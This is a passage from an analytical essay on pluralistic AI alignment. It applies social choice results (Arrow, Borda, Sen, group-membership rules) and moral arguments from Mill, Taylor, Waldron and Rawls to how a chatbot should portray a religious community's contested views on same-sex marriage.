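Arrow proved that no method meets them all. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw the usual lesson that a method has to give up some independence if it is to avoid dictators and vetoes. Many methods do so, and they can disagree. In the paper's example, 23 people rank three options:

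| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Under the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. An instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. The head-to-head results form a cycle, because X beats Y, Y beats Z (13–10) and Z beats X (15–8). A third method, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest of these victories, X's over Y, and Y wins.

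A developer who says that a model reflects "what people prefer" leaves out an important detail if they don't say how they combined those preferences. But Arrow's theorem applies only when a group needs one collective ranking. If two groups can each have their own answer, nobody has to combine their rankings.

### "Mission Impossible"

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mission Impossible* that no language model can be morally aligned with every group. They count a model as universally aligned in a context if every group finds every answer it might give there acceptable. Their argument assumes that each group's moral views are consistent, that groups sometimes disagree about whether an answer is acceptable, and that the model must give an answer at least one group accepts.

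Impossibility follows only if no answer is acceptable to all groups, which is a stronger condition than the paper's stated assumption. Suppose group A accepts answers 1 and 2, and group B accepts answers 2 and 3. The groups disagree about answers 1 and 3, but a model that always gives answer 2 satisfies both. Cases with no mutually acceptable answer may be less common than the paper suggests, since Stray and colleagues found at least one response with high approval from both sides on each of their 20 political issues.

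Habib and colleagues also argue that a compromise can fail every group. Suppose each of N groups gives its own favoured answer a value of 1 and every other answer a value of ε, and the model picks among the N favoured answers at random. The average value for each group is:

(1 + (N − 1)ε) / N

If ε is 0.1, this is 0.55 with two groups and 0.325 with four. If every group needs at least 0.4 to be satisfied, the model satisfies both groups when there are two and none when there are four. However, a developer need not randomise evenly. Always giving one group's favoured answer produces the same total value and fully satisfies that group.

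The most important premise is that groups judge the same answer in the same context. In the paper's notation, the model is π(a | c), the probability of answer a in context c, and the context can include the user's words. One model can therefore give different answers to "Should shops close on the holy day?" and "What do members of A think about closing shops on the holy day?", because the two questions are different contexts. Habib and colleagues accept this in their proposals, which include separate expert models for different groups.

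Suppose 60% of a town belongs to group A, which wants shops closed, and 40% belongs to group B, which wants them open. Each group accepts only an answer that states its own view, unless the question names the other group. The table shows how often people get an answer they accept.

| What the model does | Members of A | Members of B | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A's view | 100% | 0% | 60% |
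| Gives A's view 60% of the time and B's view 40% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Gives each view half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives the view of whichever group the question names | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Always giving the same default answer fails the smaller group completely. Randomising the answer helps the smaller group but fails the larger group more often. Answers that depend on which group the question names fail neither group, because B has no objection to an accurate report that A wants the shops closed.

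Naming a group no longer helps when A's view is about B. Suppose 70% of A's members distrust B, and a user asks what A's members think of B. The question already names A, so the model cannot separate the groups further. A's members may accept only an answer that includes the distrust, and B's members may accept only one that leaves it out. The model could tell A's members that 70% distrust B and tell B's members that 30% do, but then it would be misinforming B's members about A. The impossibility argument is strong in this case because both groups are judging the same answer to the same question.

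### When each group controls its own portrait

One way to settle such disputes is to give each group the final say over its own portrayal. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) examines similar rights for individuals, starting from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal because it would let your neighbours choose the colour of your walls. Sen gives individuals the final say over at least one personal matter each. He proves that, if people may have any preferences, such rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer X to Y whenever everyone does.

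Sen's example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread. If each man decides about his own reading, society ranks nobody reading it above the prude reading it, and the neighbour reading it above nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, so society's preferences form a cycle, according to Econlib.

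The same structure can arise with portraits of groups. This is only an illustration, because Sen's theorem is about individuals and the example assumes that each group has a single ranking. Suppose groups A and B dislike each other, and a frank portrait of either group includes its dislike of the other. A is embarrassed by its dislike and wants the model to leave it out, but would mind even more if the model repeated B's insults about A. B is proud of its dislike and wants the model to report it, but wants even more for the model to reveal A's dislike of B.

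| Outcome | Portrait of A | Portrait of B | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both soft | Softened | Softened | 1st | 3rd |
| Only A frank | Frank | Softened | 2nd | 1st |
| Only B frank | Softened | Frank | 3rd | 2nd |

"Both soft" and "only A frank" differ only in A's portrait, so A decides between them and chooses "both soft". Likewise, B decides between "both soft" and "only B frank", and chooses "only B frank". But both groups prefer "only A frank" to "only B frank", so each of the three outcomes loses to another. Adding a fourth outcome, with both portraits frank, doesn't help if A still prefers its own portrait softened and B still prefers its own frank.

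The cycle would disappear if each group cared only about its own portrait, but groups that dislike each other usually care about both. Describing the issue in each group's own terms wouldn't reliably remove the conflict either. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can still clash with the Pareto principle when people understand the same events differently. A and B could also agree to a frank portrait of A and a softened one of B. What users learned about B would then depend on that agreement instead of on what B's members think.

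### Who counts as a member

Someone has to decide who belongs to a group before the group can control how it is portrayed, or before anyone can use a survey to check the portrayal. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, treat this decision as a social choice problem. Everyone in a society has an opinion about who is a J, and a rule combines those opinions into a list of members. The paper mentions practical cases, such as deciding who is a Sikh when Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples.

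They propose five conditions:

- If everyone agrees that a person is a J, or that a person is not, the rule follows them.
- The rule treats two people alike if their positions in the pattern of opinions are the same.
- Gaining a supporter never costs a person membership, and losing one never confers it.
- Whether a person is a J depends only on opinions about that person and on who else is a J.
- If anyone considers themselves a J, the group is not empty, and if anyone considers themselves an outsider, it does not include everyone.

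Only one rule meets all five, which is that a J is whoever considers themselves a J.

A different set of conditions leads to dictatorship. Suppose everyone agrees that there are some Js and some non-Js, and the rule has to respect this. *A Proof for ‘Who is a J’ Impossibility Theorem* (Saporiti, 2011) explains that any rule must then ignore a consensus, let a person's status depend on opinions about other people, or let one person decide. For example, suppose person 1 says the Js are 1 and 2, person 2 says 1 and 3, and person 3 says 2 and 3. Each has two votes out of three, so majority voting makes everyone a J, although all three people said that somebody was not.

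Accurate portraits of the same community can show different amounts of dissent, depending on the rule for who counts as a member. In the earlier example, most people who dissented from a community's marriage rules left it, and the rate of dissent was 30% with the leavers and 12.5% without them. Under self-definition, the right figure depends on whether the leavers still consider themselves members. If a religious leader decides who is a member and excludes both the leavers and the remaining dissenters, the rate is zero.

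*Group identification with (incomplete) preferences* describes a family of rules between these extremes, including the "consent rules" that Samet and Schmeidler introduced in 2003. Under a consent rule, a person who claims membership needs a certain number of others to agree. A low number comes close to self-definition, and a higher number gives the community more control. Most of this research is limited to sorting people into members and non-members, but real classifications can be much finer. Cho and Ju (2017) note that the UK census of 2011 recognised 18 ethnic categories and the Chinese census of 2010 recognised 56.

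Kasher and Rubinstein call their analysis a purely logical exercise and do not claim that self-definition is always right. They suggest that someone who rejects self-definition in a particular case should look for the condition they disagree with. For example, self-definition makes more sense for a political identity than for a profession, since people don't become surgeons by calling themselves surgeons.

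### Preference training as a vote

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train a reward model to predict which of two answers reviewers will prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when reviewers differ in ways that aren't captured in the reward model's input, the model ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer would win against the other answers.

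Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the minority. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes, and mentioning the grants benefits each of them by 10 points but leaves every other user 1 point worse off. The net benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user, yet 80% of users prefer the answer that omits the grants. Comparisons between answers record which one a person prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that gave most weight to the strongest feelings could serve extremists.

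A Borda count can also rank a softened portrait above a frank one that most reviewers prefer. Suppose 55 reviewers rank a frank portrait first, a softened one second and a refusal third. The other 45 rank the softened portrait first, the refusal second and the frank portrait third.

| Answer | Wins against frank | Wins against softened | Wins against refusal | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
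| Softened | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The frank portrait wins both its head-to-head comparisons, but the softened one has the highest score because nobody ranks it last. Without the refusal as a candidate, the frank portrait would have won 55–45, so an irrelevant alternative changes the result. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that Borda rewards broad acceptability over strong support, and critics say this favours bland answers. This example, with its invented numbers, shows how ordinary preference training could soften portraits even if nobody set out to debias the model, but it isn't evidence that this happens in practice.

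The result also depends on how many versions of each answer the reviewers see. Suppose they see nine paraphrases of the frank portrait, one softened portrait and one refusal. If they split evenly between the paraphrases, each frank version would score 51% and the softened portrait 50.5%. This is a practical problem because language models often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, although somebody has to define "close".

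Real training departs from the theorem, whose proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. With more restricted reward models, training can rank one answer above another even when every reviewer prefers the second. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training, which turns the method into the Copeland rule. This rule ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, so it would put the frank portrait first in the example above.

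Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the voting method openly. A jury could rank the answers to each prompt, and a stated rule could combine their rankings before training. They also show why the choice of rule affects whether reviewers report their views honestly. Suppose two reviewers give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. The average is 5, but the third reviewer can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way. If the developer used averages, a reviewer from B who disliked a frank description of A would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

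### Giving each view its share

Several methods are meant to preserve disagreement, but only some give a minority its share. A maximal lottery assigns each answer a probability so that no other mix of answers would beat the chosen mix on average in head-to-head votes. If one answer beats every other, it gets a probability of 100%, so in a 60/40 split between two answers, the majority's answer appears every time. The lottery gives several answers a chance mainly when majority preferences form a cycle.

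Halpern and some of the same colleagues proposed a more proportional method in 2025. They train a small set of reward models whose combined votes match how reviewers divided on each pair of answers. If reviewers split 60/40, reward models that prefer the first answer could get 60% of the weight, and those that prefer the second could get 40%. A developer could then choose between the resulting models at random, or show the user an answer from each. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a related approach using multi-winner voting rules, which elect several answers that together represent the voters. A list of three answers would still usually leave out a view held by 5% of voters.

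Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate AI systems for different groups, just as friends who disagree about dinner can go to different restaurants. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily, and a government agency might need one system for everyone. Separate systems also wouldn't settle a dispute over how group A's system describes group B.

Experiments show that keeping disagreement in the training data changes what a model learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. The raters disagreed roughly 85% of the time. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating, which may partly be because majority voting leaves fewer ratings to learn from. The result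 is about toxicity, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model portrayed any group more faithfully.

Jo tested accuracy more directly by training a small Llama model on the real distribution of answers to Pew's opinion questions. On questions the model had not seen, the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But the benefit for another topic depended on how closely that topic was related to the training questions, and a version trained on answers from a game show lost its creative abilities.

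Proportional methods also leave open whose views the proportions should match. If 60% of reviewers belong to A, a model that perfectly preserves the reviewers' disagreement about how to portray B will give A's preferred portrait of B 60% of the time. To portray B faithfully, the model should match the answers that B's members give about themselves, however few of them are reviewers.

### Is a portrait a matter for voting?

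This suggests an objection to using social choice theory here at all. Whether 70% of A's members distrust B is a question of fact, so neither a vote nor the public's wish for a lower figure has any bearing on the answer.

Voting can sometimes help find facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a result that Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a jury has the same, independent chance of being right, and that chance is better than random, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member. With three jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and with 101 jurors it is right about 98% of the time. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger juries do even worse.

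People's judgements of a rival group can easily fall into the second case. In the cross-partisan study, for example, Democrats greatly underestimated Republicans' concern for the environment. Asking more Democrats would not have corrected this shared mistake, but surveying Republicans would have, because it measures their concern directly.

The objection therefore succeeds for the content of an attributed claim. If a model reports how many members of A hold a view, the figure should come from evidence about A, and no vote by A, B or the majority should change it. This also avoids the cycle in the Sen example, since evidence, not either group, decides both portraits. However, both groups may dislike the result.

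The objection leaves some of a developer's decisions open. Evidence can show that 70% of A's members distrust B, but not whether a two-sentence answer to "What are A's members like?" should mention it. It also can't settle who counts as a member of A, or which view a model should give when a question names no group. In each case, several answers are true, and people can reasonably want different ones. Social choice theory can help with these decisions because it shows the trade-offs in each way of combining people's preferences.

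## The moral arguments for and against portraying contested views

Philosophers have argued for and against repeating a community's views when those views hurt other people. Most were writing about books, laws and schools, so their arguments need extra premises before they apply to AI.

The same invented case will test five of these arguments. A user is about to marry into a devout religious community and asks a chatbot what its members think of same-sex marriage, and why. Eighty percent of the members believe that God made marriage for a man and a woman. The other 20% accept same-sex marriage, and some of them are gay. Thirty percent of all members believe that homosexuality is a mental illness, although the World Health Organization stopped classifying it as one in 1990. A frank answer reports all of this and attributes each belief to the people who hold it. A softened answer says only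 that members hold a range of views on marriage and care deeply about family. Neither answer takes a side on same-sex marriage.

### Understanding

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends the open discussion of unpopular opinions. Its chapter *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion* suggests this argument:

1. People who don't know the reasons against their opinion have poor grounds for holding it.
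2. To know those reasons properly, people must hear them at full strength from those who believe them.
3. Many people will learn about a community's views mainly from a chatbot.
4. So a chatbot should pass on the community's reasons at full strength.

Mill wrote that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," and thought this described 99 in 100 educated people, including those who argue fluently for their opinions. He exempted mathematics, where all the arguments are on one side, but thought that in morals, religion and politics, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the case for its rivals. Someone who supports same-sex marriage and assumes that its opponents are merely squeamish will have no answer to a theologian who argues that marriage exists for raising children. An opponent who has never heard why gay couples want to marry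 is in the same position.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) finds a similar commitment in Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later work of John Rawls, who all thought real conflicts of value should stay visible when people deliberate. The softened answer goes against this commitment because it hides such a conflict.

However, Mill's demand to hear from believers also counts against chatbots. He said it was not enough to hear opponents' arguments from one's own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations attached. A chatbot is much like such a teacher if its developers trained it to disapprove of the view. Mill did say that if an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. But devout communities exist, and many of them publish, so a chatbot would come closer to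 what Mill wanted by quoting their members and pointing the user to their writings than by paraphrasing them.

Mill also wanted the best arguments, which may not be the most common ones. An answer that followed Mill would give the strongest theological case against same-sex marriage even if few members had ever heard it. It would state the claim about mental illness and then show why it fails, as Mill did with outdated scientific theories. But it could leave out the figures of 80% and 30%, because knowing how many people hold a view doesn't help anyone answer it. Mill's argument therefore supports presenting the reasons for a view frankly more than it supports reporting accurately how many people hold it.

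Some users, such as a gay man who grew up in the community, have probably heard the reasons for years, so a frank answer could hurt them and teach them nothing. The chatbot usually can't identify who is asking, so a developer might reserve frank answers for researchers. Mill discussed a similar arrangement in the Catholic Church, which let trusted clergy read heretical books to refute them, while lay people needed special permission. He thought this gave an elite more "mental culture" than everyone else, but no more mental freedom.

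### Recognition

In *The Politics of Recognition* (Taylor, 1992), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that other people's picture of a group can damage its members. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) concerns the wrong of not being believed. Together they suggest an argument on the community's behalf:

1. People form their identity partly through how others see them, so a false or demeaning picture can harm them.
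2. It is also a wrong to discount what people say because of a prejudice against their group.
3. A softened portrait gives a false picture of the community and discounts what its members say about themselves.
4. So softening the portrait wrongs the community.

Taylor's examples are women, Black people and colonised peoples, some of whom came to accept others' picture of them as inferior. Fricker's best-known example of testimonial injustice is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a jury disbelieves because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts. Women harassed by colleagues were in this position before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

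Both ideas could apply to believers. Suppose believers say they oppose same-sex marriage because of scripture, but the chatbot reports that they fear social change. It has replaced their account of their reasons with an outsider's. If reviewers preferred that answer because of prejudice against religious people, the result would resemble testimonial injustice. Secular readers may also lack a concept that believers rely on, such as marriage as a sacrament, and they won't learn it from a chatbot that calls everything "traditional values".

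The argument is weak where it claims that a softened portrait causes harm. Taylor worried about contemptuous pictures, whereas the softened answer makes the community look kinder than it is. Members might still resent a chatbot that avoids mentioning their convictions, but that is much less serious than the "crippling self-hatred" Taylor described.

Gay people can make the same argument, and they have at least as strong a claim. The belief that they are mentally ill is the kind of demeaning picture Taylor had in mind, and gay members of the community grow up with it. Recognition is therefore a reason both to describe the community accurately and to be careful about spreading this belief.

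It is less clear whether powerful groups can make this complaint. Fricker distinguishes incidental injustices from systematic ones, which affect a person in work, law, politics and the rest of life. If a chatbot misdescribes an established national church, the injustice may be incidental, but a small immigrant congregation is more likely to suffer a systematic one. By this standard, misdescribing a powerful group is still wrong but usually less serious. Some communities are hard to classify because they dominate one town and face ridicule everywhere else.

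For groups with derogatory views, the most useful idea is Taylor's distinction between a presumption and a verdict. He thinks people should approach an unfamiliar culture expecting to find something of value in it, but nobody can demand a favourable judgement as a right, any more than they can demand that the air be hot or cold. He limits even the presumption to cultures that have shaped whole societies over a long time, so a major religion would qualify but a recent sect might not. He also accepts that liberalism can't be neutral between all cultures. Writing about the controversy over Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses*, he called liberalism "a fighting creed" that has to draw a line at incitement to assassination. On this view, the chatbot owes the community a careful account of its beliefs, which need not be flattering.

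In *Rethinking Recognition*, Nancy Fraser objects to basing recognition on group identity at all, because this encourages people to treat identities as fixed. Opposition to same-sex marriage could then become a sign of membership, and gay members, like other internal minorities, would look like defectors. Fraser prefers to ask whether institutions stop some people from taking part in social life as equals. A chatbot's softened answer rarely does this to believers, but an employer who thinks that homosexuality is a mental illness might do it to gay people. A defender of the recognition argument can reply that the chatbot should recognise individual members, including the 20% who accept same-sex marriage. The argument then supports the frank answer, because that answer shows the disagreement within the community.

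### Harm

The case for softening comes from philosophers who think that speech can damage a group's standing in society:

1. Speech can wrong people by lowering their social standing, even if it leads to no violence.
2. A chatbot that passes on a demeaning view of a group lowers that group's standing.
3. Developers should avoid doing this when the cost of avoiding it is small.
4. So developers should have the chatbot soften the view or leave it out.

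In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Jeremy Waldron argues that people need assurance that they can work, shop and send their children to school as members of society in good standing. Abusive posters and leaflets undermine this assurance. Waldron thinks the law should protect people against the loss of standing, but not against mere offence.

Rae Langton's *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993) explains how words could lower someone's standing directly. Langton builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that people do things by speaking, such as promising or marrying. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa enacted that Black people could not vote, the words imposed a lower status rather than describing one. Such acts require authority, and a passer-by who said the same thing would have changed nobody's rights. Langton applies this idea to pornography, which she argues can rank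 women as inferior.

The usual reply is that reporting a belief is different from asserting it, so a chatbot's statement that "about 30% of members believe that homosexuality is an illness" does not rank anyone. Waldron's argument also applies poorly to chatbots, because everyone in the street sees a poster, but usually only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer. Waldron notes that hate speech laws usually leave people free to express a similar opinion in moderate terms, so the community itself could publish its doctrine of marriage.

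Waldron's concern with assurance even gives a reason against softening. If the user's brother is gay and plans to attend the wedding, he needs to know that some guests may regard him as ill. The softened answer would make him feel secure without giving him any reason to.

Defenders of the harm argument can answer that repeating a claim to many people may do damage even when the chatbot attributes it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite research showing that repetition can make false claims feel truer. They are discussing a model that echoes a user's own mistake, so this evidence doesn't directly cover attributed reports. But readers may remember a claim after forgetting who made it. If a million people read the frank answer and one in a hundred forgot the attribution and believed the claim, that would be 10,000 people.

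To measure this effect, researchers could give one group of readers the frank answer, a second the frank answer with a note on the medical evidence, and a third the softened answer. A few weeks later they could ask everyone whether homosexuality is an illness. If that belief rose only among readers who got the frank answer without the note, developers would have a reason to add notes but not to remove the claim.

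In later work, Langton argues that speakers can change what listeners accept by taking it for granted, unless somebody objects. A description of a community's beliefs can do this through its wording. "Members believe that homosexuality is an illness" reports the belief without saying whether it is true, whereas "Members want to help people recover from homosexuality" presupposes that there is something to recover from. A model could easily produce the second sentence as a polite description of the community, even though it comes closer to asserting that homosexuality is an illness than the blunter first sentence does.

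These moral arguments do not settle what governments may require. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses users' right to receive information, which may make some ways of regulating chatbots illegitimate. That right could count against a law banning frank portrayals of contested views, but it would not obviously stop a company from choosing to soften them. Brown also considers whether AI developers have speech rights as corporations. If they do, a law requiring frank portrayals could face a similar objection.

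### Public reason

John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) asks how a state can justify its power to citizens who disagree about religion and morality. His answer, public reason, is that it should rely on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Those who hold coercive power over people who reasonably disagree should justify its use with reasons that those people could accept.
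2. AI companies hold power of this kind when they decide how models portray communities.
3. Reasonable people reject the religious doctrine that same-sex marriage is wrong, and other reasonable people reject the moral doctrines that condemn this belief.
4. So companies should base their rules on something that both sides could accept, such as accuracy.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied much of this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that finding the true moral theory would not solve the problem, because nobody could convince everyone else of it by evidence and reason alone. Building it into powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it, and could lead to domination. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that are fair to people with different beliefs.

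One way to find shared principles is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. A believer may support human rights because human life is sacred, and an atheist because those rights promote welfare. But Gabriel warns that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature. In a review of 84 statements of AI ethics, the largest share came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented.

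Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. People choosing a rule for the chatbot this way would not know whether they would be a bishop in the community, a gay teenager there or the user's brother. They would have good reason to reject a caricature, in case they were the bishop, and to stop the chatbot from endorsing the claim about mental illness, in case they were the teenager. The choice between the frank and softened answers is harder, because the brother needs the information and the teenager may find it painful.

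Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, put more weight on process. They argue that AI should follow principles that come out of a fair process, rather than aim to follow people's intentions or be "helpful, honest and harmless". In their view, both of these common aims give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and neither adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system to everyone it affects. In the wedding case, the user, the community and gay people would all have a claim to consideration, so the user's wishes alone couldn't settle how the chatbot should answer.

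In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, Travis LaCroix (2026) accepts that a fair process can reduce conflict over who decides, but denies that it can solve the whole problem. He compares AI systems to agents whom people hire to act for them. These arrangements can fail because people's interests conflict, but also because the agent has the wrong goal or because nobody can check its work. Suppose a fair panel of believers and gay people agreed that the chatbot should describe the community accurately. The developer might still train it on ratings that reward pleasant answers, and outsiders might have no way to find out. LaCroix also doubts that the process could be entirely fair, since some participants always have more power and expertise than others. He would ask whether the system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks.

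The most disputed premise is that AI companies hold the kind of power Rawls had in mind. A company can't imprison anyone, and a dissatisfied user can often switch to another chatbot. Rawls applied his principles of justice to the "basic structure" of society. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that scholars disagree about whether this includes only legally coercive institutions or also private corporations that profoundly affect people's lives. Rawls also exempted universities, churches and other associations from public reason, which he meant mainly for officials, judges and candidates who decide basic political questions. Since chatting with an AI about one's future in-laws seems closer to reading a magazine than to appearing before a judge, public reason may not apply there either.

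*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defends the broader view that people naturally judge private companies by the standards they apply to governments, because these companies set and enforce rules about speech, visibility and opportunity. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel likewise argues that AI systems in some contexts must meet a standard of public justification. A company's power plausibly depends on how people use its model. If a welfare office used the chatbot to brief staff on local communities, a distorted portrait could affect how staff treat the people who depend on them.

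Companies may owe people a justification even if they are nothing like states. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, point out that people accept controversial decisions from unelected public health officials and car designers. They suggest this is because these decision-makers are under indirect democratic oversight and can give reasons that others can contest. Schuster and Kilov find that crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and written constitutions for AI all fail to give morally controversial outputs enough justification or legitimacy.

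Rawls's treatment of "unreasonable" doctrines seems at first to support leaving some views out. He holds that reasonable people offer others fair terms of cooperation and accept that sincere people can disagree on hard questions. Group members who think same-sex marriage is sinful can meet this test if they respect their neighbours' equal rights, but those who want the state to imprison gay people fail it. Kazeev and Phan cite a count of 67 countries that criminalise consensual same-sex activity, about a dozen of which allow the death penalty.

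Rawls thought a society might have to keep unreasonable doctrines from undermining its just institutions. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he wrote that objections to same-sex marriage as such reflect religious or other comprehensive moral doctrines, which on his view can't justify a law by themselves. But these limits apply to the reasons people give for using power. When a chatbot reports that some members of a group want to imprison gay people, it isn't offering their view as a reason for a law.

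Ratto and colleagues suggest that AI systems could treat oppressive perspectives as risks or boundary conditions instead of giving them an equal voice. This makes sense for a system that helps set policy, but in the wedding case it could lead the chatbot to leave out the belief the user most needs to know about.

### Open commitment

The last argument rejects pluralism as the main aim:

1. No developer can build a model that favours no values at all.
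2. Some widely held values are bad, so developers shouldn't aim to match what people happen to value.
3. Users can judge and challenge a developer's values more easily when the developer states them.
4. So developers should choose a moral outlook and state it openly, instead of seeking pluralism.

Kazeev and Phan want every model to meet a fixed minimum standard, which they call a floor. The model should aim to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above this floor, it can adapt to local language and customs, and to real trade-offs such as the one between individualism and collectivism. They oppose going further, because a model that faithfully copied each group's usual view of gender roles or outsiders would preserve bias and offer it as "a menu".

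One of Kazeev and Phan's main examples is the treatment of gay people. By their count, well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. They argue that a model faithful to such a country must either accommodate the majority's view, for example by treating same-sex attraction as an illness, or reject it.

Kazeev and Phan overlook the option of reporting a view as the majority's. "Most people in this country think that homosexuality is wrong" reports the view without accommodating or rejecting it. If a user asks what people there think, their standard of factual accuracy seems to require such an answer. Yet they object to a model that reproduces exactly how common misogyny is in a population. That objection is reasonable for a model that gives advice, but a model simulating survey respondents would be inaccurate if it didn't reproduce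 how common misogyny is.

Kazeev and Phan's floor also settles less about same-sex marriage than they suggest. It excludes the claim that homosexuality is an illness, which is factually inaccurate, but no measurement could show whether God made marriage for a man and a woman. They count a value among the legitimate trade-offs if no external benchmark makes one side plainly correct and a model can adopt either side without falling below the floor. Both the religious and the liberal view of marriage seem to meet that criterion. A developer who wanted the model to support same-sex marriage in its own voice would have to add another commitment, such as a principle of equality.

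A stronger version of the argument is that developers should choose a complete political philosophy for their model. A model designed to follow classical liberalism, for instance, might support both gay couples' legal right to marry and a church's right to refuse to marry them. It could still accurately describe a community that rejects gay couples' right to marry, just as a newspaper with a strong editorial line can accurately report its opponents' views.

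In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri raises the most serious objection, that stating one's values does not entitle one to impose them. Abiri credits Anthropic with being transparent in its published constitution for Claude, but argues that transparency does not make the constitution legitimate. People in dozens of countries use Claude, yet a team in San Francisco chose its values. Abiri also fears that such a thorough document will appear to settle questions that the public should still be debating. And a company can drop voluntary principles when they become inconvenient. Abiri's example is OpenAI, which had described advertising as a last resort and then announced personalised ads in January 2026.

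Abiri argues that public input is possible and would make a difference. In 2023, Anthropic consulted the American public and got a set of principles that overlapped only about half with the company's own list. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

Kazeev and Phan reply that a legitimate process can produce bad values. Majorities have often supported discrimination, and voters in a country that rejects homosexuality might choose a constitution that tells the model to call it an illness. Kazeev and Phan would instead have developers publish the floor with their reasons and let affected communities challenge it. But if the developer alone decides whether a challenge succeeds, the community in the wedding case can complain but has no power to change the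 result.

Abiri's objection is strongest when a company chooses what its model says in its own voice. A company doesn't need democratic authority to report correctly that 80% of a community opposes same-sex marriage, but its decisions about what to leave out still affect the public.

### Which premises carry the disagreement

In the wedding case, most of the disagreement is about whether passing on a demeaning view lowers a group's standing even when the chatbot attributes it. If it doesn't, little in the other four arguments counts against the frank answer. If it does, developers also have to decide whether softening the answer does only a little harm. Mill would count the user's poorer understanding as a harm, and under the recognition argument, softening may also wrong the community. Two people who both want gay people to have equal standing could therefore disagree about the frank answer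 because they make different guesses about how readers will react, and research could narrow that disagreement.

The type of belief also matters. A note can correct the claim about illness but not the belief about marriage, so a developer who considers that belief harmful can only report it, argue against it or leave it out.

Suppose the user then asks the chatbot, "Is same-sex marriage wrong?" The chatbot can no longer avoid the problem by attributing views to others, because the user is asking for its own. A company that accepts the public reason argument would have the chatbot explain the dispute without giving a verdict, which could be neutral in aim, though perhaps not in effect. A company that accepts the stronger version of open commitment would have it answer from the company's published outlook. The two companies disagree about whether an AI company's power resembles a government's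 and whether a company may promote values that it has good reason to think are right, and an experiment on readers would not settle either question.

A supporter and an opponent of same-sex marriage could both prefer the frank answer to the first question. The supporter would want the user's brother to be warned, and the opponent would want the community's reasons stated fairly. They would find it much harder to agree on an answer to the second question.

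## Which default is defensible

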